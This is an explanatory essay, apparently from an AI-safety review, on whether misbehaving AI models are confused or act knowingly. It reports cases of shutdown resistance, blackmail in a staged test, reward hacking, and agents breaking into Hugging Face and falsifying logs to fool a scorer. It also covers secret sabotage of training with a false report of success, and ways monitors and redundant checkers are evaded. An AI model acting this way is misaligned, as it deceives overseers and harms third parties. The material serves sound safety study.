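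The researchers replied that they had aimed each change only at the confusion. They had also designed the changes for R1 and tried them on o3 only once, so they had not searched through dozens of variations for one that worked. But they accepted that the other experiments answered their objection. They said that they had not investigated o3 rigorously and that their remarks about it could mislead people. Their o3 result is therefore inconclusive. The R1 result is stronger because the confusion appeared in R1's reasoning before anyone tested for it, though the researchers agreed that they should try the other experiments on R1 too.

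The critic also worried more broadly about relying on a model's reasoning, because training can teach a model to rationalize a convenient action as what the user wanted. An investigator who reads this reasoning would record the action as an honest misunderstanding.

### Two conflicting instructions

Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models mathematics problems and a way to disable a mechanism that would shut them down. Several models disabled it, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation.

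Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who also advised the study of R1, investigated the shutdown resistance. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recounts that the models were told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which took priority. When the investigators clarified that the shutdown did, the resistance disappeared. Gerson and Aditya add that it disappeared even when the models learned they would be wiped and replaced. That detail is the most telling, because a model that wanted to survive should have resisted harder.

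These models clearly knew that they were disabling a shutdown mechanism, but they didn't know which instruction mattered more to the user. The experiment is evidence against the models having a strong drive to keep running, though a weak drive might also give way to a firm order.

### A model that avoids work

The fullest published case concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a small programming job in which the model had to add an automatic check to a software library and then save its work. The library already contained many errors that the check detects, so the check blocked the save. The model could either fix them all or disobey its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, and its reasoning included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

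If the model was avoiding effort, it would take the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly as the number of errors fell. If it had mistakenly thought it should leave the errors alone, it would sometimes have given that advice when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did. The investigators concluded that the shortcut was intentional.

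They then tested whether the model thought the user would disapprove of the shortcut. A model that expected disapproval might try to hide the shortcut, so they let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine. A narrow option would miss the shortcut, and a broad one would catch it. The model did not choose the narrow option more often after taking a shortcut than after doing the job properly. It also sometimes wrote that its approach was more proper than the user's.

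The investigators call this real laziness without substantial evidence of misalignment, and say they could easily be wrong. The model might have recognised a test or misunderstood the choice, or it might have known that the user would object and been unwilling to hide the shortcut. Tests like this could also miss concealment because they produce too few shortcuts. Suppose 200 runs produce 26 shortcuts, and the model has a 5% chance of trying to hide each one. The chance of seeing no attempt is $0.95^{26}$, or about 26%.

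A model may judge an act differently when asked about it in the third person than when asked about its own conduct. In a guessing game from the same line of research, Kimi K2 Thinking could cheat by reading the secret number from a file. It called this legitimate 80% of the time when researchers asked during its own run, but never when they described the same act in the third person. The model could evidently recognise the act as cheating, but that doesn't show whether it saw it that way while playing. The game's program also revealed where the file was, so the model may have taken finding it as part of the puzzle.

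### What "benign" covers

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a benign explanation. In several, the model misread its situation. Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results when the real ones contained defamatory claims about Anthropic, apparently because it mistook the claims for text planted to hijack it, which it had been trained to ignore. Other Claude models refused to help with certain safety research, perhaps because they mistook the requests for attempts to get around their safeguards. Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one tool, but broke that rule after the tool stopped working properly. It followed the rule once the instructions covered that possibility.

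In other cases the explanation is benign, but the model may well have known what it was doing. In 86% of runs of one staged test, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who were about to delete it. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed an instruction to consider how the situation affected its ability to pursue its goals. That instruction pushed the model towards blackmail, but the result doesn't suggest that the model failed to recognise its threat as blackmail. Anthropic also traced some reckless actions by Claude Mythos Preview to its eagerness to finish the user's task despite the risks.

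So these ten cases are a good reason not to assume that a model acted out of self-preservation or malice, but they are much weaker evidence that misbehaving models are usually confused.

### Cheating that a model can recognise

Clearer instructions did not stop o3 from cheating on programming tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested o3 on software and research tasks and reported the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a fast program for a calculation, but it wrote one that took the answer from the scoring system and interfered with the timing.

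METR found such behaviour in 0.7% of o3's runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where the model could see the whole scoring program. After o3 proposed the plan for the fast program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan respected the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted.

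A correct answer to a later question shows only that the model could recognise cheating. Like the person who absent-mindedly drives to an old address, it may not have used that knowledge at the time. METR also added instructions, such as to solve the task in the intended way or not to cheat, and ran each version 20 times. The instructions made almost no difference. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR admits that this scenario was contrived and that o3 may have noticed. Even so, a model that had only misunderstood the rules should have cheated much less once it was told them, just as R1 stopped scoring low.

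A model can also know it is cheating without hiding it. The cheating misled anyone who looked only at the score, but o3 openly described what it was doing in its reasoning and output. In another task, it often tried to read a list of answers that didn't exist. METR counted this as reward hacking, although the model was confused about its surroundings while trying to cheat.

Some later results suggest that knowing misconduct becomes more common as models improve. *Model Incrimination* reports that reward hacking is strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones. Kimi K2 Thinking, for instance, often copied test answers into a prompt it was supposed to improve, but stopped when it had to note after each step whether it was at risk of doing so. The investigators attributed the copying to poor judgement. By contrast, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often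 cheats at puzzles, even when instructed not to, but mostly plays fair against a human opponent. Its cheating therefore depends on something it registers about the situation, perhaps whether anyone would be worse off.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to use a particular flaw in a program to reach a hidden piece of data. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had been given one of these.

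OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined in. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's efforts to cheat and because they tended to help their peers. At least one agent called the activity malicious and refused to take part, so these models were able to recognise that it was wrong.

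The same agents knew that what they were doing was wrong, but they were badly mistaken about why they needed to do it. They had quickly found a way to work out the hidden data without using the flaw. But they believed that a scorer would read the records of their actions and reject answers obtained this way, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI was running no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

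Some agents also tried to hide what they had done. At least 20% of the agents in the sample wrote about tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% managed to falsify a few entries, all in small tests. In every case the investigators saw, the stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. The investigators read all this in the agents' written reasoning, which the agents made no effort to disguise.

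The evidence about motive comes largely from that reasoning. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model, so they couldn't change a detail and see whether the model still joined the attack. They had six days at OpenAI, and the company set the period they could examine and could remove confidential information from the report. They also had to rely on AI systems for much of the reading, and they describe those systems as often unreliable. So many agents wrote so plainly that it would be surprising if all of them had misunderstood the rules. It is less certain how far each agent's stated reasons explain its actions.

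### A real network described as a simulation

Anthropic has had to revise a public judgment about what its models believed. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into real companies' systems during security exercises, and it later found a fourth. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. At first Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they could see was simulated. By September the company regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

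The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and they judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, only 1% of the model's steps included a clear statement that the evidence came from real systems.

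Part of that difference may be reasonable. The copies were answering a direct question, and they didn't have the earlier context, including the instruction that there was no internet access. A model with that instruction should start out expecting a simulation. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{strength of the evidence}$$

Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that the network is real. Seeing something ten times as likely on a real network as on a simulated one raises that to about 9%, so "simulation" is still the sensible answer. A second independent clue of the same strength raises it to about 50%, and a third to about 91%. Clues that a good replica would reproduce together count for less. Over hundreds of steps, Mythos 5 moved the other way. When asked soon after it decided to publish the package, it usually acknowledged that its actions might affect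 real systems, but when asked later, it rarely did.

Anthropic also edited the record to make the network look more real and let the model continue from there. At one point, this raised how often Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real from about 11% of runs to 88%, but it carried on just as often. It stopped using its original route only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet. When asked about possible harm, it acknowledged some in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when told that the operators would not see its reply.

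Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is already doing. The company found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. A tool that describes activations in words described the network as real at 44 of the 234 steps where the model called it simulated, but such tools can produce false descriptions. As with other divided models, neither "it knew" nor "it didn't know" describes the case well, because the model had the information but its own reasoning kept that information from changing what it did.

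The other two incidents that Anthropic examined closely went differently:

| Model | What it wrote about its target | What made it stop in later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It was part of a simulation | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet |
| Internal research model | It was part of a simulation, until it recognised a real company | A sentence in its own reasoning that the target was real |
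| Claude Opus 4.7 | It was real, but part of the exercise | A clear notice that access was forbidden |

Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that it had permission because the company had almost the same name as the exercise's fictional target. Evidence that the company was real made no difference to its behaviour. A banner forbidding access cut the share of runs in which it touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and a more forceful note cut it to zero. This looks like a careless mistake about permission. When Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack, the model conceded every time that nobody had. A pointed question can prompt that concession by itself, but the banner's effect doesn't depend on the model's own account.

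The research model seems to have been the most inclined to stop. When Anthropic let it abandon the exercise without penalty, it always did so within four steps of finding that its original target had gone offline. Without that option, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns that started from the point where it had recognised the real company.

### A staged act of sabotage

The clearest recent example of plain strategic concealment comes from a simulation. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) cast Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the main research agent on a fictional AI project. The project team planned to train a model further to remove certain concepts from it. In the story, Gemini had objected on the model's behalf, and the project leader had overruled the objection.

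In the run the researchers describe most fully, Gemini reasoned that the team would restart the job if it cancelled it openly, so it had to "intervene subtly". It altered the job so that the training had no real effect. Then it considered whether to mention this, decided not to, and reported that the job had finished successfully. When the project leader asked detailed questions, Gemini admitted what it had done and wrote that it had hidden its actions to avoid detection. A misunderstanding seems unlikely to explain this behavior.

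Gemini secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, and in 8 more it interfered but told the team. Of the other eleven models, only one acted secretly, in one of its 20 runs. Many of the eleven acted on their objections openly, so Gemini differed from the rest mostly in how often it hid its interference.

Gemini also remarked in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so the remark made little visible difference. But *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treats such settings as puzzles or simulations in which it should play along. If it was doing that here, it knew it was deceiving the project leader in the story but may not have thought it was deceiving a real person.

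### Which cases come to light

Nobody has collected a representative sample of misconduct that could be used to estimate how often models know what they are doing when they misbehave. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted their scenarios to particular models, so their rates do not apply to ordinary use. The list of ten benign explanations is not representative either, because its purpose was to persuade readers that such explanations are common. Scoring errors can also produce false reports of misconduct. In one series of tests, OpenAI's o1 seemed to be scheming until the researchers read the transcripts and found that their program had counted an empty file as a violation.

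Staged tests are also hard to interpret when a model justifies harm by saying that nothing is real. In Anthropic's simulated version of its security exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. A model that does badly in such a test could therefore still behave well in the real world, but that is little reassurance because Mythos 5 applied the same reasoning to a real network.

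A model that recognises a test may also hide its misconduct, and training can have a similar effect. METR warns that penalising the cheating a monitor catches may teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and cites OpenAI research in which this happened. If obvious cheating disappears after such training, investigators lose their easiest evidence and can't assume the cheating has stopped.

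A model's reasoning can mislead monitors too. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the real incident, because the model's talk of a simulation led the system to classify them as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the system flagged about half of the actions.

This affects which cases investigators see. Suppose models commit 50 harmful acts out of confusion and 50 knowingly, and overseers notice 80% of the confused acts but only 20% of the knowing ones, because the models hide them. Investigators will see 40 confused acts and 10 knowing ones, and may conclude that 80% of harmful acts come from confusion. If the next models hide better and overseers notice only 10% of the knowing acts, confusion will account for 89% of the cases investigators see, even though the models misbehave as often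 and for the same reasons as before.

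## Which kind of failure does more harm and is harder to catch?

Confusion could cause most misconduct and still do less harm than knowing failures. Suppose that in one year models make 1,000 confused errors costing $10,000 each and 10 knowing ones costing $5 million each. The confused errors cost $10 million in total and the knowing ones $50 million. Nobody has real figures for this. There are reasons to expect a knowing failure to get further before anyone stops it, but an ordinary mistake can also become a disaster.

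### Why a knowing failure could do more harm

Random errors partly cancel out. Suppose an AI system pays 10,000 invoices and randomly overpays or underpays each one by $100. The net error is typically about $10,000, because it grows with the square root of the number of invoices. If the system instead overpays one favoured supplier by $100 on all 10,000 invoices, the company loses $1 million.

A confused system can also err in one direction, for instance by always misreading the same supplier's invoices. But a cap on payments to that supplier would limit the damage, whereas a system trying to enrich the supplier may look for another way to pay it.

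A system with a purpose may also wait for an opportunity to misbehave, which makes its failures harder to catch. If confusion makes a model fail on one task in 1,000, in tests as well as in use, a test of 10,000 tasks will almost certainly reveal the problem, since the chance of seeing no failure is $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.005%. But if a model misbehaves only when nobody can check its work, even a test ten times as long will miss it.

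Shah and colleagues describe how this might happen with a coding system that earns a reward for each change that goes into a product. The system learns to get its changes accepted rather than to write good code, and takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. The developers come to trust it, so they give it more access and check it less. It then adds a security hole that lets it put code into the product without review.

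A human simulator's false answers also occur where checks are weakest, because it answers correctly wherever the overseer can tell what is true. But it has no plan to avoid detection, so it will not look for a way around a new check.

Correction can also fail. METR warned that penalising the cheating a monitor catches may only teach a model to cheat in other ways. If a monitor catches 60 of 100 shortcuts before such training and none afterwards, the model may have stopped taking shortcuts, or it may be taking 100 that the monitor misses. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may want to keep a monitor's verdicts out of training.

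Training could turn a knowing failure into a confused one. In one hypothetical scenario, training rewards a trading system for profit and penalizes it whenever it is caught trading on inside information. The system might come to believe that its trades were legitimate, perhaps by forgetting the fraud. Asking the system what it knows might then not uncover it.

Testing doesn't always expose confusion either. The pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals did well on X-rays from those hospitals, and KataGo beat nearly every ordinary opponent despite miscounting loops. A test exposes confusion only if its cases resemble the ones that cause trouble in use.

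### Three independent checkers

Engineers often use redundancy to catch errors. Suppose three checkers examine every answer, and each independently misses 10% of errors. All three will miss the same error only 0.1% of the time ($0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$), so about 10 out of 10,000 bad answers will get through.

This assumes that the bad answers aren't chosen to get past the checkers. Suppose instead that a system drafts 10,000 bad plans, about 10 of which all three checkers would approve, and submits one of those 10. The checkers will pass it. They are as accurate as before, but their accuracy no longer limits how often a bad plan gets through.

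If there were a fifth checker of the same quality, probably none of the 10,000 drafts would fool all five. But a system that could draft a million plans would still find about 10 that would.

This can happen even if the system doesn't want to deceive anyone. It can result from the SmartVault's search keeping whichever plan produces the best-looking footage, or from training that rewards a model whenever the checkers approve. But if good plans are easy to find and score as well as bad ones, the search may never settle on a bad one.

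### Mistakes that models share

Even errors caused by ordinary confusion may not be independent. Companies often use one language model to check another, and models trained on similar text may share misconceptions.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two checkers. Let $a$ and $b$ be their chances of accepting a false claim, and let $r$ be the correlation between their errors. The chance that both accept it is

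$$ab + r\sqrt{ab(1-a)(1-b)}$$

If two checkers wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims, and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, when the weaker checker repeats every mistake the better one makes.

The effect can be larger still with three checkers. Suppose all three miss the same 4% of errors, and each independently misses 6.25% of the rest. Each still misses 10% overall, but all three now miss about 4% of errors, forty times the 0.1% expected if their misses were fully independent. The correlation between any two of them is 0.375.

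Measured correlations can be about this high. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A panel of $k$ judges with average correlation $\bar{\phi}$ is worth

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent votes, which comes to 2.18 for these nine. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli treated the most common answer among 100 people as correct and included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings.

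Comparing models' answers may be less effective at catching errors on questions of law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a much smaller test of 46 difficult science questions, in which all four models got six questions wrong. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were confident about the wrong answers they shared.

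Shared mistakes also seem to become more common as models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if different companies had made them. This may be partly because capable models mostly fail on misleading questions, or on questions whose official answer is wrong.

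In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a measure that allows for differences in accuracy. They also found that models acting as judges favour models that resemble them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

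Mixing models from different families helps only a little. In tests with one type of probe, Gorbett and colleagues found that it reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both checkers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. The checkers' error rates also matter, because a more independent checker is no improvement if it makes more mistakes.

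Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no answer key. Each checker judges a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. But a checker that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent, so nobody can tell it from a correct checker without knowing the answer. Probes trained on both claims in each pair often made this kind of error. This training can therefore make confusion harder to detect, even when nothing in the system is trying to hide it.

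Shared judgements can also do harm outside AI oversight. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview at any firm. If each firm had picked at random, only about 0.3% would have got none ($0.75^{20}$). Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the difference is error, but any suitable applicant whom the models all underrated was rejected by every firm.

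Correlated confusion therefore removes much of the protection that redundancy gives, but it weakens checking less than a model that searches for whatever the checkers will approve. In the example with the traps, about 96% of errors from confusion are still caught by at least one checker, while a model that searches could submit a trap every time.

### How an ordinary error becomes a disaster

The industrial accidents that Hägele and colleagues forecast could happen without an AI deliberately evading a check. In a fast, tightly linked system, the damage from an error may spread before anyone can catch it. This happened in the American stock market on 6 May 2010, with software far simpler than today's AI.

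That afternoon, a fund company set out to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program that did the selling was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the regulators' account quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

A rule of selling 9% of trading volume makes sense if high volume means there are plenty of buyers. But much of the volume that afternoon came from fast automated traders passing the same contracts back and forth. When 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the rule requires selling 900. If reselling raises the volume to 50,000, the rule requires selling 4,500, even though no new buyer has arrived.

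The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the middlemen in this market never held more than about 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not absorb sales on that scale. Other traders were buying the contracts and selling the underlying shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

Schapiro (2010), who headed the stock market regulator, described the results to the Senate in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure*. The main indexes fell more than 5% in five minutes and recovered almost completely within the next few minutes. The prices of 326 securities dropped by more than 60%, and some shares sold for a penny or less. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

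In the statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a member of the futures regulator, concluded that there was "no one culprit" for the 2010 flash crash. Prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market around that time, so error may not have been the only cause. But the selling program concealed nothing, so making it more honest would not have helped.

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) use the crash as a warning about AI in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They expect future systems to work in larger and more closely connected settings, where more feedback loops will lead to more extreme events. A plain error also contributed to Anthropic's security incidents of 2026, in which a misconfigured network let models out of an exercise and into real companies' systems.

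An automatic safeguard ended the fall in the contracts by pausing trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, although some individual shares kept falling. Regulators then introduced similar halts for any major share whose price moved 10% in five minutes. These simple safeguards can work against an error because an error involves no attempt to get around them. They also depend on being able to stop and undo the damage, and the release of a pathogen can't be undone the way an exchange can cancel a trade.

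### Why DeepMind treats mistakes and misalignment differently

Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of DeepMind's main plan largely because they expect existing precautions to prevent the worst of them. In settings where people must guard against deliberate attack, defences that can stop an attacker should also stop an accident. For AI, they recommend gradual deployment and keeping models away from decisions where a few wrong actions could be catastrophic, such as the use of nuclear weapons. They also recommend "shields", separate systems that check whether an action is safe before it goes ahead.

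Mistakes could still cause severe harm. For example, an AI doing scientific research might invent something dangerous without understanding the danger. Military rivals might also deploy systems despite the risks because they fear falling behind.

People also have to look in different places to catch the two kinds of failure. If the reason for a harmful action lies in the model, overseers who knew everything the model knew could in principle catch it by examining the model. But examining the model won't reveal a fact it lacked. For example, a medical system that sees only digital records will contain no trace of a warning that one doctor gave another in the corridor.

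This is a good argument for separate lines of research, but the judgement about severity is less convincing for systems that interact. Shah and colleagues count something as a mistake only if a short series of one system's outputs directly causes the harm. They put harm from many interacting systems under "structural risks", which they also leave out of the plan. The Flash Crash fits neither category well. It involved many systems, but it was over within the hour, and Shah and colleagues expect structural risks to leave plenty of time to respond.

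### Remedies for each kind of failure

Most remedies are much better suited to one kind of failure than to the other:

| Remedy | Effect on confusion | Effect on unreported knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| More varied training data | Supplies exceptions to false patterns | Little, if nobody can label the new cases correctly |
| Calibrated uncertainty and abstention | The model passes doubtful cases to people | Little, if the model has learned to sound as sure as people would be |
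| Shields and automatic pauses | Stop the dangerous actions that designers foresaw | A model with a purpose may find another route |
| Elicitation and interpretability | Little, if the model holds nothing closer to the truth | Could bring out what the answer omits |
| Rewards for honesty | Encourage a model to admit doubt | Help if the honesty carries over to questions nobody can check |

More varied data can reduce confusion, but it can't cover every strange case. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of stop signs, which a self-driving car may encounter on a shirt, on the side of a bus or upside down in a police officer's hand. They suggest adding simulated cases that would be hard to collect on real roads.

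A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, it rains on 70% of the days for which a calibrated model gives a 70% chance of rain. Suppose such a model answers 800 questions with 99% confidence and 200 with 60% confidence. It will get about 88 wrong, 80 of them among the 200 less certain answers. If it hands those 200 questions to people, only about 8 of its own errors remain.

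This fails when a model is confidently mistaken. KataGo put its chance of winning above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues consider calibration on unfamiliar data the harder part of the problem.

Good calibration is also weak evidence that a model reports what it knows, because developers measure calibration on questions whose answers people know. A human simulator could be 99% sure that the diamond is safe and be right in 99% of the cases that people can check. It would be just as sure if someone had swapped the diamond for a fake that people couldn't detect.

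Elicitation is meant to get the truth from a model that knows it but doesn't report it, although present methods are weakest on questions without known answers. Even if it worked, it wouldn't help the grass classifier on the beach, which has no better answer to give.

A company that catches its model misbehaving may have to choose a remedy before it knows the cause. Suppose a simple filter costs $1 million and is enough if the model was confused. Stronger protection costs $10 million and also prevents a $1 billion loss if the model was acting on purpose. The stronger protection is worth the extra $9 million if the chance that the model was acting on purpose is above 0.9%. With stakes like these, a company can be fairly sure that its model was confused and still be right to prepare for deliberate misbehavior. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that, instead of withdrawing the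 model, the company could accept a less useful one in return for closer monitoring.

### Checking whether the usual reason applies

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proposed an alarm that might work even if no one knows which kind of failure to expect. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* begins with many cases in which a camera shows a diamond in a vault and the diamond really is there. Researchers look for an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, of why the model predicts a picture of a diamond in those cases. The explanation might be that the model represents a stable arrangement of atoms that keeps reflecting light into the lens.

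For each new plan, they then ask whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture doesn't change, but the explanation no longer applies because the diamond's atoms did not stay where they were.

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas ARC's version looks for unusual ways of arriving at an output. Suppose the strength of the model's prediction is the sum of two internal signals:

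$$f = d + t$$

Here $d$ reflects a diamond in the vault, and $t$ reflects tampering that makes the camera show one. In the normal cases, $d$ averages 0.9 and $t$ is always 0. In a new case, $d$ is 0 and $t$ is 0.9. The total is still 0.9, so the output looks normal, but all of it comes from $t$ instead of $d$. The alarm could go off even though the researchers had never seen an example of tampering. Real networks do not separate these signals so neatly, so the method needs a general way of finding explanations.

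ARC hopes this would also expose strategic concealment. A model might predict accurately throughout training in order to survive, then give false answers once deployed to serve a goal of its own. Its true and false answers would both draw on its knowledge of the world, but through different mechanisms.

The same test could catch some confusion. ARC gives the example of a program that looks for squares in noisy images. It normally responds to a square that somebody drew, but occasionally four stray lines happen to form one. The program then reports a square by mistake, and for an unusual reason.

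ARC suggests an experiment that closely matches the distinction between confusion and unreported knowledge. When a language model writes a story in which a character answers a question wrongly, the model may not know the right answer, or it may know it but judge that the character wouldn't, or would lie. Researchers would collect many wrong answers that the model wrote without knowing the right one, then test whether the method can pick out a wrong answer that the model wrote knowingly.

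However, the method would miss confusion that was there from the start. If a classifier shown an empty meadow answers "cow" because of the grass, it is giving that answer for its usual reason, so the method would not flag it.

False alarms are another problem, because harmless new situations may also change how a model reaches its answer. Suppose one use in 10,000 is harmful, and the alarm catches every harmful use but also goes off for 1% of harmless ones. In a million uses, the alarm would catch 100 harmful ones and raise 9,999 false alarms. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that operators who get too many false alarms stop paying attention to them.

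ARC's proposal is only a research plan. When ARC published it, it had no adequate definition of an explanation and saw a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible. ARC suggested practising on models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes their behaviour, because researchers who install the trigger know that a second mechanism exists. Even a perfect alarm would not be enough in some high-stakes situations, because shutting the system down might itself cause a catastrophe, or the people responding to the alarm might be unable to work out what the model should have done.
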